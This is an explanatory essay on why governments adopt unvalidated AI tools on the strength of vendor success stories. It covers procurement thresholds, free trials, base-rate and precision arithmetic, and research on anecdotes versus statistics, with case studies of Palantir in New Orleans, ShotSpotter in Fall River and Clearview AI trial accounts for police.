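# Success Stories and the Adoption of Unvalidated AI in Government

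## How public agencies buy AI and what validating it means

Public agencies use artificial intelligence to detect gunshots, read licence plates, estimate how dangerous a defendant is, translate for residents and draft documents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines AI broadly as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. Agencies seldom build such systems themselves, and instead buy them from private companies or accept them as gifts or trials. They should find out whether a tool works before putting it into daily use.

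Many agencies have skipped that step. They often based the decision on a success story, an account of one case or one impressive total that is offered as proof that a tool works but leaves out the failures and any comparison. For example, a detective might name a killer after a computer match, or a fraud unit might announce the millions it recovered. Such accounts can be true. Officials rely on them partly because of how governments buy technology.

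### The normal route

Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the cities could not develop their own AI. All of them bought it under the same rules they use for pencils and school buses.

Under those rules, a large purchase starts with a request for proposals, a document in which the city describes what it needs and invites companies to bid. A committee then scores the companies' written proposals. One procurement specialist showed the researchers a past IT purchase in which ten employees had each scored every vendor from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. The evaluators then met, compared scores and picked three companies to give a live demonstration. After choosing a winner, the city signs a contract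 that sets the price, the period and each side's obligations. Some cities also put every contract to a council vote, which lets the public see it.

Public agencies do surprisingly little testing when they buy AI. The IT staff who review software usually check whether it is secure, easy to use and compatible with the city's existing systems. They tend to assume that it does what its makers programmed it to do, which is reasonable for a payroll system but much less so for a tool whose outputs are guesses. Cities also had to sign contracts before they could use systems behind a vendor's paywall, and several employees regretted the terms only after harm had appeared. By then the agency faces lock-in, the cost and disruption that keep it with a vendor after a trial or contract ends. One city had trouble reaching its vendor and found that its contract allowed five support calls.

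Some cities now ask vendors to complete a questionnaire published by the GovAI Coalition, a network of over 600 public bodies. Its 23 open-ended questions cover training data, testing and performance. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues read 39 completed copies for *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) and found that 21 gave no performance results, though 18 of those 21 mentioned a metric. Another vendor reported 90% response accuracy from "internal testing" but didn't describe the tests. Vendors told the researchers that they saw the form partly as advertising, since the coalition posts completed copies in a searchable registry, and that they worried about legal exposure and competitors. Some officials wanted advertising too. One city finance specialist cared only about how the AI solved the problem, not how it worked. The questionnaire can still start a useful conversation between buyer and vendor,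 which is roughly how the researchers suggest using it.

### Routes around it

All of this applies to purchases above a certain price. Duchicela, Jaffe and colleagues (2023), in *Are Procurement Thresholds Slowing You Down?*, describe three dollar thresholds that cities usually set. Below the first, an employee can buy with a government purchasing card or collect a few quotes. Above the second, the city must run a formal competition, and above the third, the council must approve the purchase. The thresholds vary widely. Houston sends contracts over $50,000 to its council, while San Diego sends only those over $3 million.

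Thresholds exist for good reasons. When Ann Arbor, Michigan, raised its council threshold from $25,000 to $75,000, the council had 40% fewer purchases to vote on, and the change affected only 4% of the value of the city's contracts. For most goods, the price is a fair guide to how much can go wrong. A procurement director told Johnson's team that the rule was meant to "triage risk" by dollar value.

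With AI, a low price does not mean low risk. A cheap subscription can handle confidential records or influence a decision about someone's child. One of the seven cities ran a generative AI pilot for $5. In another, an employee used a free transcription tool that might have passed residents' information to the company behind it. Johnson and colleagues found that scrutiny of an AI tool depended heavily on its price, and that in some cities the staff responsible for AI governance could not see what their colleagues had acquired. An IT director whose city let departments do their own buying said there was little oversight or visibility of purchases below the threshold.

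Some cities could review AI tools even when they were free. One large city sent even donations through central review, with a contract and a scope of work. Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review that could cover free tools, and in one of those three, an official turned down a vendor who said basic performance figures were proprietary.

The researchers also conclude that cities acquire AI "most often" outside formal competition. That is harder to establish from 19 interviews, because nobody counted purchases and the sample came through personal contacts and leaned towards large cities. Their account of the routes cities use is better supported, and other interviewers heard the same thing. *The surprising shifts in how the public sector is buying AI*, from the non-profit Open Contracting Partnership, draws on interviews with more than fifty practitioners and experts in the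 United States, Europe and elsewhere, who described AI arriving through free pilots, grants, academic partnerships and new features in software that agencies already had.

Agencies can also buy AI by joining another government's contract, which officials call piggybacking. The second city adopts the terms the first one negotiated and often doesn't reopen them, so if the original contract has no clause on testing, the second city often goes without one too.

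Grants shift the cost to someone else. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, a federal security grant covered the $50,000 annual cost of the city's gunshot detection system, according to GBH News' *Police support ShotSpotter after Cambridge City Council votes to end gunfire detection* (2026). The council still voted in May 2026 to end the system, against the advice of the city manager and the acting police commissioner. Grants can also run out. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that campaigns against police surveillance and wants cities to refuse such offers, gives the example of Sumner, Washington, where a $50,000 grant paid for the whole first year of a licence-plate camera system and the city then owed roughly $39,000 every year.

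Vendors also offer free trials, which give agencies access at no or nominal cost, often outside normal purchasing review. Clearview AI gave individual police officers trial accounts for its face-search tool, and AI companies have offered their assistants to US federal agencies for one dollar. EFF notes that in many places, no one outside the department has to review a police trial.

On all of these routes, an agency learns about the product mainly from the people selling it. Johnson and colleagues write that sales representatives had considerable influence over what cities knew about AI, largely through demonstrations that served as sales pitches. In several of the accounts, vendors shared only what officials asked for, and officials new to AI often didn't know what to ask. One team bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor that it might give residents false information. A privacy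 specialist in a large city said her department did request performance statistics but couldn't tell whether the numbers were good.

### Two tools that came free

In February 2012, New Orleans Mayor Mitch Landrieu signed an agreement for free use of crime-forecasting software from Palantir, a data-analysis company with large military and intelligence contracts. In return, Palantir got access to city data to train its forecasting. The software linked people, cars, weapons, addresses and social media posts across police databases, Type Investigations (2018) reported. A police analyst would start with someone who had been shot and look for associates, and the city compiled a list of roughly 3,900 people at high risk of shooting someone or being shot. Police and social services used the list to choose people for meetings that combined a threat of prosecution with an offer of training and work.

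The president of the city council and the head of its criminal justice committee learned about the donated software from reporters, six years into its use. Johnson, Silva and Heidari (2025), in *Want Accountable AI in Government?*, attribute this to the donation, since no money changed hands and so nothing triggered the usual checks. That explains most of it, though perhaps not all, because New Orleans has a strong-mayor system in which the council doesn't approve police contracts anyway. A paid licence would still have appeared in the budget, where councillors could have noticed it and asked about it.

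Meanwhile, the gift became a success story. In January 2014 James Carville, a well-known political consultant, told a radio audience that murders had fallen by probably a third since the project began, without mentioning that he was a paid adviser to Palantir. That August a Palantir marketing executive wrote to the Chicago police about the company's "proven outcomes in supporting homicide reduction in New Orleans". Chicago never bought the $3 million package on offer.

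Murders in New Orleans did fall for about two years, but it is unclear whether Palantir's software contributed. Nicholas Corsaro, a criminologist who helped evaluate the city's violence programme, found no statistically significant decline dating from the programme's launch in the neighbourhoods it targeted. Corsaro hadn't known that Palantir's forecasts fed into the programme, so the evaluation tested the whole effort and can't isolate the software's effect. It was still the closest thing to a test of the claim that the software reduced murders, and its results did not support that claim. Two weeks after the exposé, the mayor's office said it would not renew the agreement, according to Type Investigations' *New Orleans Ends Its Palantir Predictive Policing Program* (2018).

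Fall River, Massachusetts, paid for ShotSpotter, a system of microphones meant to detect gunfire and alert police to its location. It would cost the city $90,000 in the first year and $120,000 a year after that. The district attorney contributed $50,000 of forfeited money, according to WBSM's *Shot Spotter System Coming to Fall River*. By the summer of 2017, the police wanted to drop the system. Security Sales & Integration's *Mass. Police Dump ShotSpotter in Favor of Video Surveillance* reports that 21 of that year's 51 alerts had been false, and that the deputy chief, Al Dupere, said the system had never led the department to a suspect. The only benefit he cited was that the sensors had picked up two different guns in one shooting, which was "somewhat helpful". Officials attributed part of the problem to the city's hills, which interfere with how sensors locate a sound, and the company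 had said more sensors were needed.

ShotSpotter then kept the system running at no charge and offered to help find grant money. In a joint announcement in December, ShotSpotter (2017) said that Dupere, by then chief, had committed to seek funding for a renewal. Four months later, Dupere put accuracy at about 50%, compared with the 90% promised when the city signed up, and the microphones had missed all seven shots in a killing that February. The mayor would not pay $120,000 a year for that performance, and the company switched the system off, according to Government Technology's *After Too Many Shots Missed Fall River Mass Ends Deal with ShotSpotter*.

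Fall River nearly renewed after the free months out of goodwill. It decided not to, probably because it had a promised figure and its own record of what officers found on arrival, neither of which New Orleans had.

### What validation means

Fall River's complaints involve two separate errors, false alarms and missed gunshots. A buyer needs to know how often each happens, and a single accuracy figure may not show either rate.

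*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses an international standard's definition of validation, which is confirmation by objective evidence that something meets the requirements of "a specific intended use". Evidence that a gunshot detector performs well in a flat city therefore doesn't validate it for a hilly one. NIST also asks for test cases that represent the conditions in which the tool will be used. In practice, validating a tool means measuring its errors and benefits on cases like those it will handle, against a standard set beforehand. A pilot, meaning limited use before full adoption, can go smoothly without validating the tool. To validate it, the pilot needs a fixed measure of success and something to compare the results with.

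A hypothetical child welfare agency is responsible for 100,000 families, and in 200 of them a child will come to serious harm. The agency buys a tool that flags families. A flag is a signal that a person, place or claim deserves action. The tool correctly flags 80% of the 200 families and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm will occur | 160 | 40 | 200 |
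| No serious harm | 4,990 | 94,810 | 99,800 |
| Total | 5,150 | 94,850 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases examined that have the problem the tool looks for, here 200 in 100,000, or 0.2%. A false positive is a flag on a case without that problem, and the tool produces 4,990 of them. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 160 of 5,150, or about 3%. For every family correctly flagged, caseworkers will visit about 31 that were wrongly flagged.

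That result surprises most people, because 80% and 5% sound like the marks of a good tool. And in a sense it is one. It is 16 times as likely to flag a family in danger as a family that isn't, since 80 divided by 5 is 16. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, calls this number the likelihood ratio and shows that, together with the base rate, it completely determines precision:

odds that a flag is right = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

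Before any flag, the odds that a given family is in danger are 200 to 99,800, or 1 to 499. A flag multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio of 16, making them 16 to 499, which is the same 3% chance. For a flag to be right half the time, the likelihood ratio would have to be 499. If the tool still caught 80% of the endangered families, its rate of wrong flags would have to fall from 5% to about 0.16%. Pollanen estimates that the risk tools American courts use for defendants have likelihood ratios between 2 and 6 when predicting violence.

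The formula also shows why precision measured in one place doesn't carry over to another. COMPAS, one of those court tools, was right in 47% of its high-risk flags for violence in a dataset from Broward County, Florida, where 17.3% of defendants went on to a new arrest for violence. Pollanen calculates that the same tool's precision would drop to 12% where that rate is 3%. This assumes that the likelihood ratio stays the same, which is uncertain. To know its own precision, an agency has to measure it on its own cases.

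Accuracy is an even less useful measure. The imaginary child welfare tool classifies 94,970 of the 100,000 families correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate, but a tool that never flagged any family would be 99.8% accurate.

Whether 3% precision is acceptable depends on what a flag leads to. Making 31 unnecessary calls to reach one child who needs help may be reasonable when the call is friendly and comes with an offer of childcare. The errors are harder to justify if a flag sends an investigator to the door and creates a file that stays with the parents for years. Pollanen similarly limits the argument to decisions as serious as locking someone up. The agency has to decide what precision it can accept, and it should do so before the results come in.

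In each of the 160 families the tool correctly flagged, a caseworker visited and a child was in danger. The agency could publish three of these rescues a week for a year, all accurately reported, and readers would still learn nothing about the 4,990 families who were visited for no reason or the 40 the tool missed. Publishing more success stories wouldn't help, because they leave those families out.

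Reports on gunshot detection show the same gap between counts of successes and rates of false alerts. In Winston-Salem, North Carolina, police recovered guns or shell casings in more than 600 incidents that the system flagged. In New York, an audit by the city comptroller found that 87% of the alerts to which police responded were not shootings. KVIA, a Texas television station, reported both. For Chicago, a summary from the University of Michigan (2026) gives 89% of alerts with no gun crime found. These percentages may overstate false alarms, since a person can fire a gun and leave no trace. A system can lead to 600 recoveries even if most of its alerts are empty, so a police chief needs the percentage to judge how useful the next alert is likely to be.

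The rescue stories also don't show what would have happened without the tool. If the agency had drawn 5,150 families by lottery instead, about ten of the 200 endangered children would have been in those families, and caseworkers would have had ten real rescues to talk about. The agency would also find some children through the teachers, doctors and neighbours who already phone in their worries. To learn what the tool adds, the agency needs a comparison group of similar cases handled without it. The agency could have the same 160 stories whether the tool added a little or a lot. If staff in a matching set of 100,000 families find 150 of the 200 endangered children without the tool, it has added about ten. If they find 40, it has added 120, and it would be a mistake to give it up.

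Comparisons can surprise both supporters and critics of a tool. In Winston-Salem, police reached gunfire flagged by ShotSpotter significantly faster than gunfire reported by phone, which is the benefit the company advertises. In Detroit, researchers found no meaningful effect on response times and no effect on the number of arrests for shootings, according to the University of Michigan summary.

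## What research says about stories, statistics and officials' decisions

A tool can produce a true rescue story every week and still be wrong about most of the families it flags. Since around 1980, psychologists have tested whether such stories persuade people anyway, and their results are more mixed than the usual warnings about anecdotes suggest.

### Vivid stories in the laboratory

In a 1980 study by Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett, people thought less well of welfare after reading a vivid story about one person who abused the system. According to the textbook summary in Macmillan's *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes*, this happened whether the researchers had described the person as typical or atypical of welfare recipients.

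People who have just learned that a case is unusual have little reason to generalise from it. Readers of a vendor's customer testimonials are in much the same position, since they know that companies publish the good ones. If the welfare result carries over, knowing this does little to stop them from generalising.

Other researchers had trouble finding such effects. In 1982 Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence for the vividness effect, the idea that concrete, emotionally interesting information persuades people more than abstract information does. They called the effect "weak if existent at all". Blondé and Girandola revisited that verdict in a 2016 meta-analysis, *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, which pooled 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. Vivid messages shifted attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations and intentions by 0.39. The shift in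 attitudes means that the average person who saw the vivid version was more favourable than about 62% of those who saw the plain one.

The true effect is probably smaller than that. Blondé and Girandola dropped 30 of their 57 eligible articles because they couldn't get the text or the necessary figures, and they left out studies that reported a non-significant result without giving averages. Only some of the experiments compared a story with a statistic, while many compared photographs with text or concrete words with abstract ones.

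Another meta-analysis, *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020), examined 61 papers and found that whether anecdotes or statistics persuade people more depends on how emotionally engaged they are. Anecdotes are more persuasive when the threat is severe, when the issue concerns health or when it affects people personally. Statistics are more persuasive in the opposite conditions. This would explain a lot of the earlier disagreement.

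The research doesn't give a clear prediction for public officials, though. A tool meant to prevent children's deaths addresses about as severe a threat as government faces, but the threat is to other people's children. For software that drafts memos, all three conditions favour statistics. On these results, success stories should have the most influence in policing and child protection, and the least in routine office tasks.

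Showing people statistics alongside a story doesn't necessarily stop the story from influencing them. The experiments in *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information* (2024) included summary statistics on B-12 injections for chronic headaches. Some participants also read an anecdote that added nothing to those statistics, and anecdotes still affected decisions. Stories may also make people less critical of the evidence. *Narrative visualizations*, a paper on communicating risk, cites research in which people were less likely to notice a flawed conclusion when a media report on a scientific study included an anecdote. It also notes that people become inured to anecdotes after hearing many.

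Favourable stories do not always win support for a policy. The Usher Institute's *How Different Types of Evidence Effect Public Policy Support* describes a study in which British researchers showed 901 people evidence for or against policies such as meat taxes and 20 mph speed limits. Support did not rise significantly whether people saw favourable anecdotes, favourable statistics or both, but unfavourable anecdotes lowered it. Many participants probably already had opinions about meat taxes, whereas an official considering new software may have none and so be easier to persuade with a success story.

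### What people remember a day later

A council may vote weeks after a vendor's presentation, so what its members still remember matters. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022) studied memory in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, using three hypothetical products, each with a number of reviews. Participants guessed how likely it was that a randomly chosen review was positive, and a more accurate guess gave them a better chance of winning $30.

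For one product, participants received a statistic, for example that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another, they received a story, which reported a single review and added six or seven sentences about the reviewer's experience, such as stale fish and a rude waiter. For the third, they received nothing extra. They guessed immediately and again one day later, with no new information in between, so any change between the guesses had to come from memory.

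The statistics lost 73% of their effect on beliefs in a day, while the stories lost 33%. If a statistic and a story each moved someone's estimate by 20 percentage points on Monday, about 5 points of the statistic's effect and 13 points of the story's would remain on Tuesday.

When Graeber and colleagues asked people what they remembered, memory had failed in 73% of the cases with a statistic and 39% of those with a story. There was virtually no gap between stories and statistics among people who correctly remembered what kind of information they had received and whether it was good or bad, so stories weren't more convincing to people who remembered these details. People forgot statistics more often because one set of numbers is easy to confuse with another. The gap widened as the researchers increased the number of products from one to three and then to six.

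An official who watches demonstrations by several vendors, each with its own accuracy percentage, is in a similar position. The experiment also suggests a simple remedy. When the researchers asked people to imagine a typical review while reading the statistic, it influenced their guesses more the next day, even though its effect on their first guesses was no larger. Giving officials a printed table of the statistics when they vote would presumably work even better, since they would not have to remember the figures. However, restaurant reviews differ greatly from public policy, and most purchasing decisions take longer than a day.

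### How officials weigh evidence

*What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to an official's job. In November 2025 the People Lab, a Harvard research group that studies government workers, surveyed 1,713 employees of US cities and counties. Each participant imagined working for a fictional city that wanted to reduce evictions, youth crime or staff burnout, then saw four tables, each comparing two programmes that other places had supposedly evaluated.

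The tables had 15 rows, including the size of the programme's effect, the method of evaluation, the number of people studied, the cost and the local politics. The researchers filled in each row at random. Participants then said which of the two programmes, if either, they would recommend. Because the rows varied independently, the researchers could work out how much each one changed the chance of a recommendation.

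| Difference between two programmes | Change in chance of recommendation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of no effect | 28 |
| Favourable instead of unfavourable politics | 8.9 |
| Low cost instead of high cost | 5.7 |
| Can use existing processes | 5.4 |
| Statistically significant result instead of an insignificant one | 4.2 |
| 5,000 people studied instead of 20 | 3.2 |
| Randomised experiment instead of focus group | 2.2 (not significant) |

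A randomised experiment assigns people to a programme by chance, so any later difference between them and the rest is probably due to the programme. The focus group in this study was a guided discussion in which participants reported their eviction rates and opinions. Randomised experiments deserve far more trust than focus groups, but the choice of method barely mattered to these officials. They gave a large effect about the same weight whether it came from a randomised experiment or a focus group.

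Spohn and colleagues think this may be due to a halo effect, in which one attractive quality makes people think better of unrelated ones. Officials rated programmes with large effects as having more trustworthy evaluations (by 0.33 standard deviations) and as more likely to work elsewhere (by 0.17), although the researchers had set those details independently of effect size. If anything, a surprisingly large effect from a tiny study should make a reader more suspicious, because small studies tend to exaggerate effects. An impressive number could similarly make someone buying AI less concerned that no test supports it.

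The wording of the result mattered too. If a programme cuts the eviction rate from 6% to 5%, an evaluator can call that a drop of one percentage point or a drop of 17%. Officials were over 10 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when they saw the effect as a percentage change than when they saw it in percentage points or standard deviations. James Carville used the more persuasive format when he claimed that New Orleans murders had fallen by probably a third.

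The study also has a finding relevant to free trials. The researchers asked some participants which programme they would recommend for full implementation and others which they would recommend for a pilot, and the answers did not differ. Officials in this study seem to have treated the two decisions much the same, although weak evidence should be less of an obstacle to a pilot, which is meant to produce better evidence.

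The study's weakness is its sample. The researchers emailed 227,721 people and 0.7% responded. Some messages may never have reached anyone, because the researchers had predicted the addresses from public information, but the people who replied could still differ from those who didn't. About 72% of respondents were Democrats or leaned Democratic, half had postgraduate degrees, and only 2.5% were elected. Randomisation makes comparisons within this group reliable, but it doesn't show that other officials would choose the same way. It seems plausible that a survey about evidence attracted people who like research, which would mean that officials in general care even less about method, but nobody knows whether this happened. The choices were also hypothetical.

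Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, studied the step before a recommendation, when people change their minds after seeing a result. They recruited 400 people through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, of whom about a fifth were policymakers and the rest researchers or staff of aid agencies. Participants first estimated how much programmes such as cash payments to poor families would raise school enrolment, and said how sure they were. They then saw new results and gave a fresh estimate. The researchers described the change with a formula:

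new belief = old belief + *k* × (new result − old belief)

Someone who expects a gain of 2 percentage points, then sees a result of 4 and moves to 3, has a *k* of 0.5. For an ideal reasoner, *k* depends on how uncertain the old belief is compared with the new result:

*k* = variance of old belief ÷ (variance of old belief + variance of new result)

The value of *k* should therefore be larger for more precise studies, whether the news is good or bad.

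In practice, *k* was about 0.17 higher when the new results were better than people had expected. People also paid too little attention to how precise the results were. The evidence for both biases is somewhat shaky. Many answers implied a *k* below 0 or above 1, and when the researchers excluded these, the difference between good and bad news shrank and was no longer significant. The test for neglect of precision was often not significant either. Vivalt and Coville estimate that after six typical studies, a person with both biases would expect a gain of 4.5 points and be too confident in that estimate, while an ideal reasoner would expect 4.1.

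The study found no significant difference in bias between policymakers and researchers. But policymakers started out expecting larger effects than researchers did, and were more confident in those expectations, although they said they knew less about the programmes. If the same holds for technology, many officials will be optimistic before a vendor approaches them.

One part of the study was more encouraging. Participants divided a small sum of real money between cash payments, school meals and further research, and the researchers carried out one participant's choice, picked at random. When the results for cash payments had wide margins of error, people gave that programme 8.4 percentage points less and research 5.7 points more. So they did react to weak evidence when they could see it was weak and could fund more research. Someone at a sales demonstration usually can't see how weak the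 evidence is or choose to fund more research.

Officials also care where evidence comes from. Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024), in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, had 172 policymakers and aid staff choose between pairs of hypothetical school programmes. Policymakers would accept a programme with a 5.4-point smaller effect on enrolment if a local expert recommended it, though that estimate is imprecise. They would accept a 6.4-point smaller effect if the evaluation came from their own country instead of another region. The typical cash-payment programme raises enrolment by about 5 points, so a local recommendation could outweigh its entire effect.

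Location had only a small influence on the American officials in the People Lab study, perhaps because one US city seems much like another to them. Preferring local evidence is sensible, since a tool has to work on the agency's own cases. It becomes a problem when an agency relies on a recommendation from the police chief in the next town instead of testing the tool.

None of these studies tests AI purchases directly; their participants judged eviction programmes, school meals and sushi restaurants. Officials buying an AI tool have advantages over those participants, such as weeks to think and colleagues who can object. But participants in the People Lab study had a table showing the method, cost and sample size, and no salesperson was in the room. If officials largely ignored the method when it was written down, they may well not ask for it when a vendor leaves it out.

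### When a single case is good evidence

Agencies should still pay attention to stories, because one case is enough to prove that something can happen. If a council doubts that software can ever link an old shooting to a suspect, one confirmed link shows that it can. One case can also expose a failure. If a vendor claims that its system never identifies the wrong person, a single wrongful arrest refutes the claim, and the details of the arrest may show the agency where else to look. When the microphones in Fall River missed all seven shots in a killing, the city learned that its system could miss an entire shooting, but not how often this happened, since even a system that catches 90% of gunfire will sometimes miss.

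A single case can also say something about other cases like it. The economists Bardhi and Bobkova, in the *Supplemental Appendix for "The Power of Anecdotes"*, derive how much. Suppose a tool has the same chance, *p*, of working in city A and in city B, and the correlation between the two cities' results is *ρ*. The correlation is 1 if the tool always works in both cities or neither, and 0 if the result in one says nothing about the other. After a success in city A, their formula gives, in this simple case:

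chance that it works in city B = *p* + *ρ* × (1 − *p*)

If *p* is 50% and *ρ* is 0.6, a success in city A raises the estimate for city B to 80%. With a correlation of 0.1, the estimate rises only to 55%. A story should therefore count for more when the buyer's city is more like the one in the story. A success also raises the estimate more when it is less expected. If people initially gave the tool a 20% chance, one success with a correlation of 0.6 raises their estimate to 68%, a jump of 48 points instead of 30. Bardhi and Bobkova call these two properties of an anecdote reach and rarity.

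All of this assumes that nobody chose city A because the tool had succeeded there, but vendors do choose their examples that way. If a company has 100 client cities, a good version of its tool might help 60% of them and a poor version 5%. A buyer who picks one client at random and finds a success has strong evidence for the good version, because a success is 12 times as likely with it as with the poor one. But if the company picks the client, it needs only one success among the 100, and even with the poor version it would have one more than 99% of the time. Its success story is therefore almost worthless as evidence of which version the buyer is getting.

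Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues (2022) analyse a similar situation as a game in *Communicating with Anecdotes*. One player has several pieces of evidence and shares one with a second player, who then makes a decision. The two want somewhat different decisions, so the first player is tempted to share a biased anecdote, but the second still learns something if they correct for the bias. A buyer might do this by asking how many clients the vendor had to choose from. The buyer learns quite a lot if a vendor with 100 clients can offer only a lukewarm story.

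Critics choose their stories too. A campaigner who looks through enough departments will find a wrongful arrest connected with almost any police technology. Like a vendor's story of a rescue, that arrest doesn't show how often the technology works or fails. But it does show that the harm is possible, which may be reason enough to demand a safeguard before anyone has measured how common it is.

A buyer wants to know the truth, but a vendor or mayor may want to win people over, and a story can be the rational choice for that. *Anecdotes or Statistics?* (Bardhi and Bobkova, 2026) models an advocate who must convince sceptical citizens of a policy. The citizens differ, and one person's outcome is a clue to the outcomes of similar people. Everyone responds more strongly to a statistic, because it covers the whole population (the "umbrella effect"). But one person's result varies far more than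 an average does, so it has a better chance of being unusually good (the "wild-card effect").

That variation helps when an average would not persuade people. Suppose people expect a policy to help 30% of citizens, but a sceptic will support it only if the figure looks higher than 50%. An average over thousands of citizens will almost certainly be close to 30%, so it won't persuade the sceptic. A single citizen's case has a 30% chance of being a success, and a success may persuade people who resemble that citizen.

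The anecdote works better when the advocate needs few supporters. If the advocate can choose how many cases to average, the best choice is a local statistic, an average over somewhat more people than the smallest group whose support would be enough. The fewer supporters the advocate needs, the closer this statistic comes to a single case. The model concerns citizens judging a policy that affects them, so it fits a public vote better than a purchasing office. But where a mayor can sign a police contract without the council, as in New Orleans, an advocate has very few people to convince.

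## Clearview AI: free trial accounts for police officers

Clearview AI, a New York company that sells a facial recognition app, built its business by winning over individual police officers. An officer uploads a photo of an unknown person, and the app looks for similar faces among pictures that the company copied without permission from Facebook, Instagram and other websites. By 2021 Clearview claimed to have more than 3 billion pictures.

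### How a face search works

Face recognition software converts each face into a set of numbers, called a template, so that two photos of the same person produce similar templates. Unlocking a phone uses a one-to-one comparison, which checks whether two faces belong to the same person. Police usually need a one-to-many search, which compares one photo with every face in a collection, called a gallery, and ranks the faces by similarity.

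The operator can set a threshold that hides faces with low scores. Without a threshold the search always returns a face, because one face has to be the most similar, even when the person in the photo isn't in the gallery. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) calls a search without a threshold "investigation" and a search with one "identification".

Suppose police search for 1,000 people without a similarity threshold. Only 500 of them are in the gallery, and for those the software ranks the right person first 99.9% of the time. About 500 of the top results will be correct, and the other 500 will be wrong. The vendor could truthfully advertise 99.9% accuracy, because that figure covers only searches for people in the gallery. A threshold would remove many of the wrong results, along with some of the right ones. Clearview's app apparently has one, since some officers say it rarely returns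 a match.

A match is therefore a lead, not an identification. Police have to confirm it with evidence that doesn't depend on the person's face, such as bank records that show where the person was. Comparing the two photos again doesn't help much, because the software chose that face for its resemblance, and a photo lineup has the same flaw. Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has sued Clearview, count at least seven people whom police wrongly arrested after a witness picked the software's candidate from a lineup. Clearview itself warns agencies in its contracts not to arrest someone solely because of a match.

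### From a trial account to a contract

BuzzFeed News obtained Clearview AI's emails to police through more than 140 public records requests. Between summer 2019 and February 2020, any officer could sign up for a free trial without a supervisor's approval, and most trials allowed unlimited searches for 30 days. Clearview told officers to "run wild" and to try the app on friends and family. An earlier BuzzFeed News article (2020) reported that the company also encouraged them to invite colleagues.

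Clearview pressed users to run many searches. Macaraniag's *Don't stop at one search* quotes the company's email to officials at the University of Texas at Tyler: "See if you can reach 100 searches. It's a numbers game." Police in Victoria, Australia, got similar emails, and at least six officers there signed up, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

This was clever sales advice. If a search has only a 2% chance of producing a useful lead, an officer who runs 100 searches has an 87% chance of getting at least one. Most officers who followed the advice would have a success to tell their supervisor about, even though the tool failed 98% of the time.

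The police department of the University of Illinois Chicago went from a free trial to a paid subscription in 2019. In February, an officer used the free version to look for someone who had stolen $1,000 worth of tools, and the app matched the suspect to a 2016 mugshot. In March, after an armed robbery over a pair of $350 trainers, a search led to a Facebook page with photos of a man in the same sweatshirt as the robber in the surveillance video. Police never brought charges in either case. That August, a Clearview employee wrote to the lieutenant involved that it was great to hear the department was "already having success solving cases". The university bought 12 months of the service for $2,500, a price at which many governments don't require competitive bidding.

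Chicago's city police also tried the app before buying it, and they spent more than the university. Another law enforcement agency recommended the app, selected officials tried it for at least two months, and on January 1, 2020 the department began a two-year contract for $49,875, according to a Chicago Sun-Times report quoted in a records appeal on MuckRock. Clearview ended that contract four months later and refunded part of the money, according to the Daily Herald's *Chicago police drop Clearview facial recognition technology*. The university had received a partial refund in April, but the records don't include the reason.

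Many software companies sell through free trials. An employee tries the product, likes it and asks the boss to pay for it. This works well for a messaging app because the employee can see whether the messages arrive. An officer who runs a face search can't tell whether a match is correct without doing the rest of the investigation. Even so, some agencies used the trial sensibly. Police in Leawood, Kansas, ran 50 searches and decided not to buy, and police in Forest Park, Illinois, stopped when their trial ended.

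The trials also bypassed the people responsible for policy. In an August 2019 email to an officer in Alameda, California, a Clearview co-founder asked whether officials would really let politics keep police from "a life-saving tool like Clearview". The city banned face recognition that December, but records suggest that officers kept using the app until at least February 2020. After March 2020, the company began requiring a superior's approval for trials. In 2021, Utah's legislature passed a bill that bars state agencies from accepting free trials from companies like Clearview.

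### The BuzzFeed News data

In April 2021 BuzzFeed News published its analysis of records of Clearview searches between 2018 and February 2020, which it got from an unnamed source. The records included more than 7,000 people at nearly 2,000 public agencies. The reporters built a table of 1,803 agencies, whose employees had run almost 340,000 searches, about 190 per agency.

They then asked every agency in the table whether it had used the app. According to the first version of the article, which FlowingData (2021) quoted, 335 confirmed that employees had tested or used it, 210 denied it and 1,161 did not answer. BuzzFeed later changed 335 to 337 and 1,161 to 1,159. The remaining 97 declined to comment, according to TechNadu's *Your Local Police Department May Have Used Clearview AI to Surveil You*.

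Fewer than one agency in five confirmed any use of Clearview AI. The denials are weak evidence that employees hadn't used the app, because 69 agencies first said no and then discovered that their employees had. If BuzzFeed counted those 69 among the confirmations, about a quarter of the agencies that first denied use were wrong. A police captain in Chula Vista, California, insisted that officers couldn't sign up for something like that on their own, then found that several had. Officials at 34 agencies told the reporters that employees had used the app without approval.

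BuzzFeed News' *Your Local Police Department Might Have Used This Facial Recognition Tool* describes most of the data's other limits. Clearview neither confirmed nor disputed the records. Some agencies were listed under misspelled names or in the wrong state. Many searches were tests, and a listing doesn't prove that an agency's leaders knew about or approved the use of Clearview.

BuzzFeed's totals are hard to use for judging the tool, mainly because they count searches and don't show how many of the 340,000 found the right person. One of the few agencies to comment on outcomes was the police department in Tacoma, Washington, where an officer ran nearly 800 searches in a year and knew of no arrests that came from them.

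### What the company claimed and what officers found

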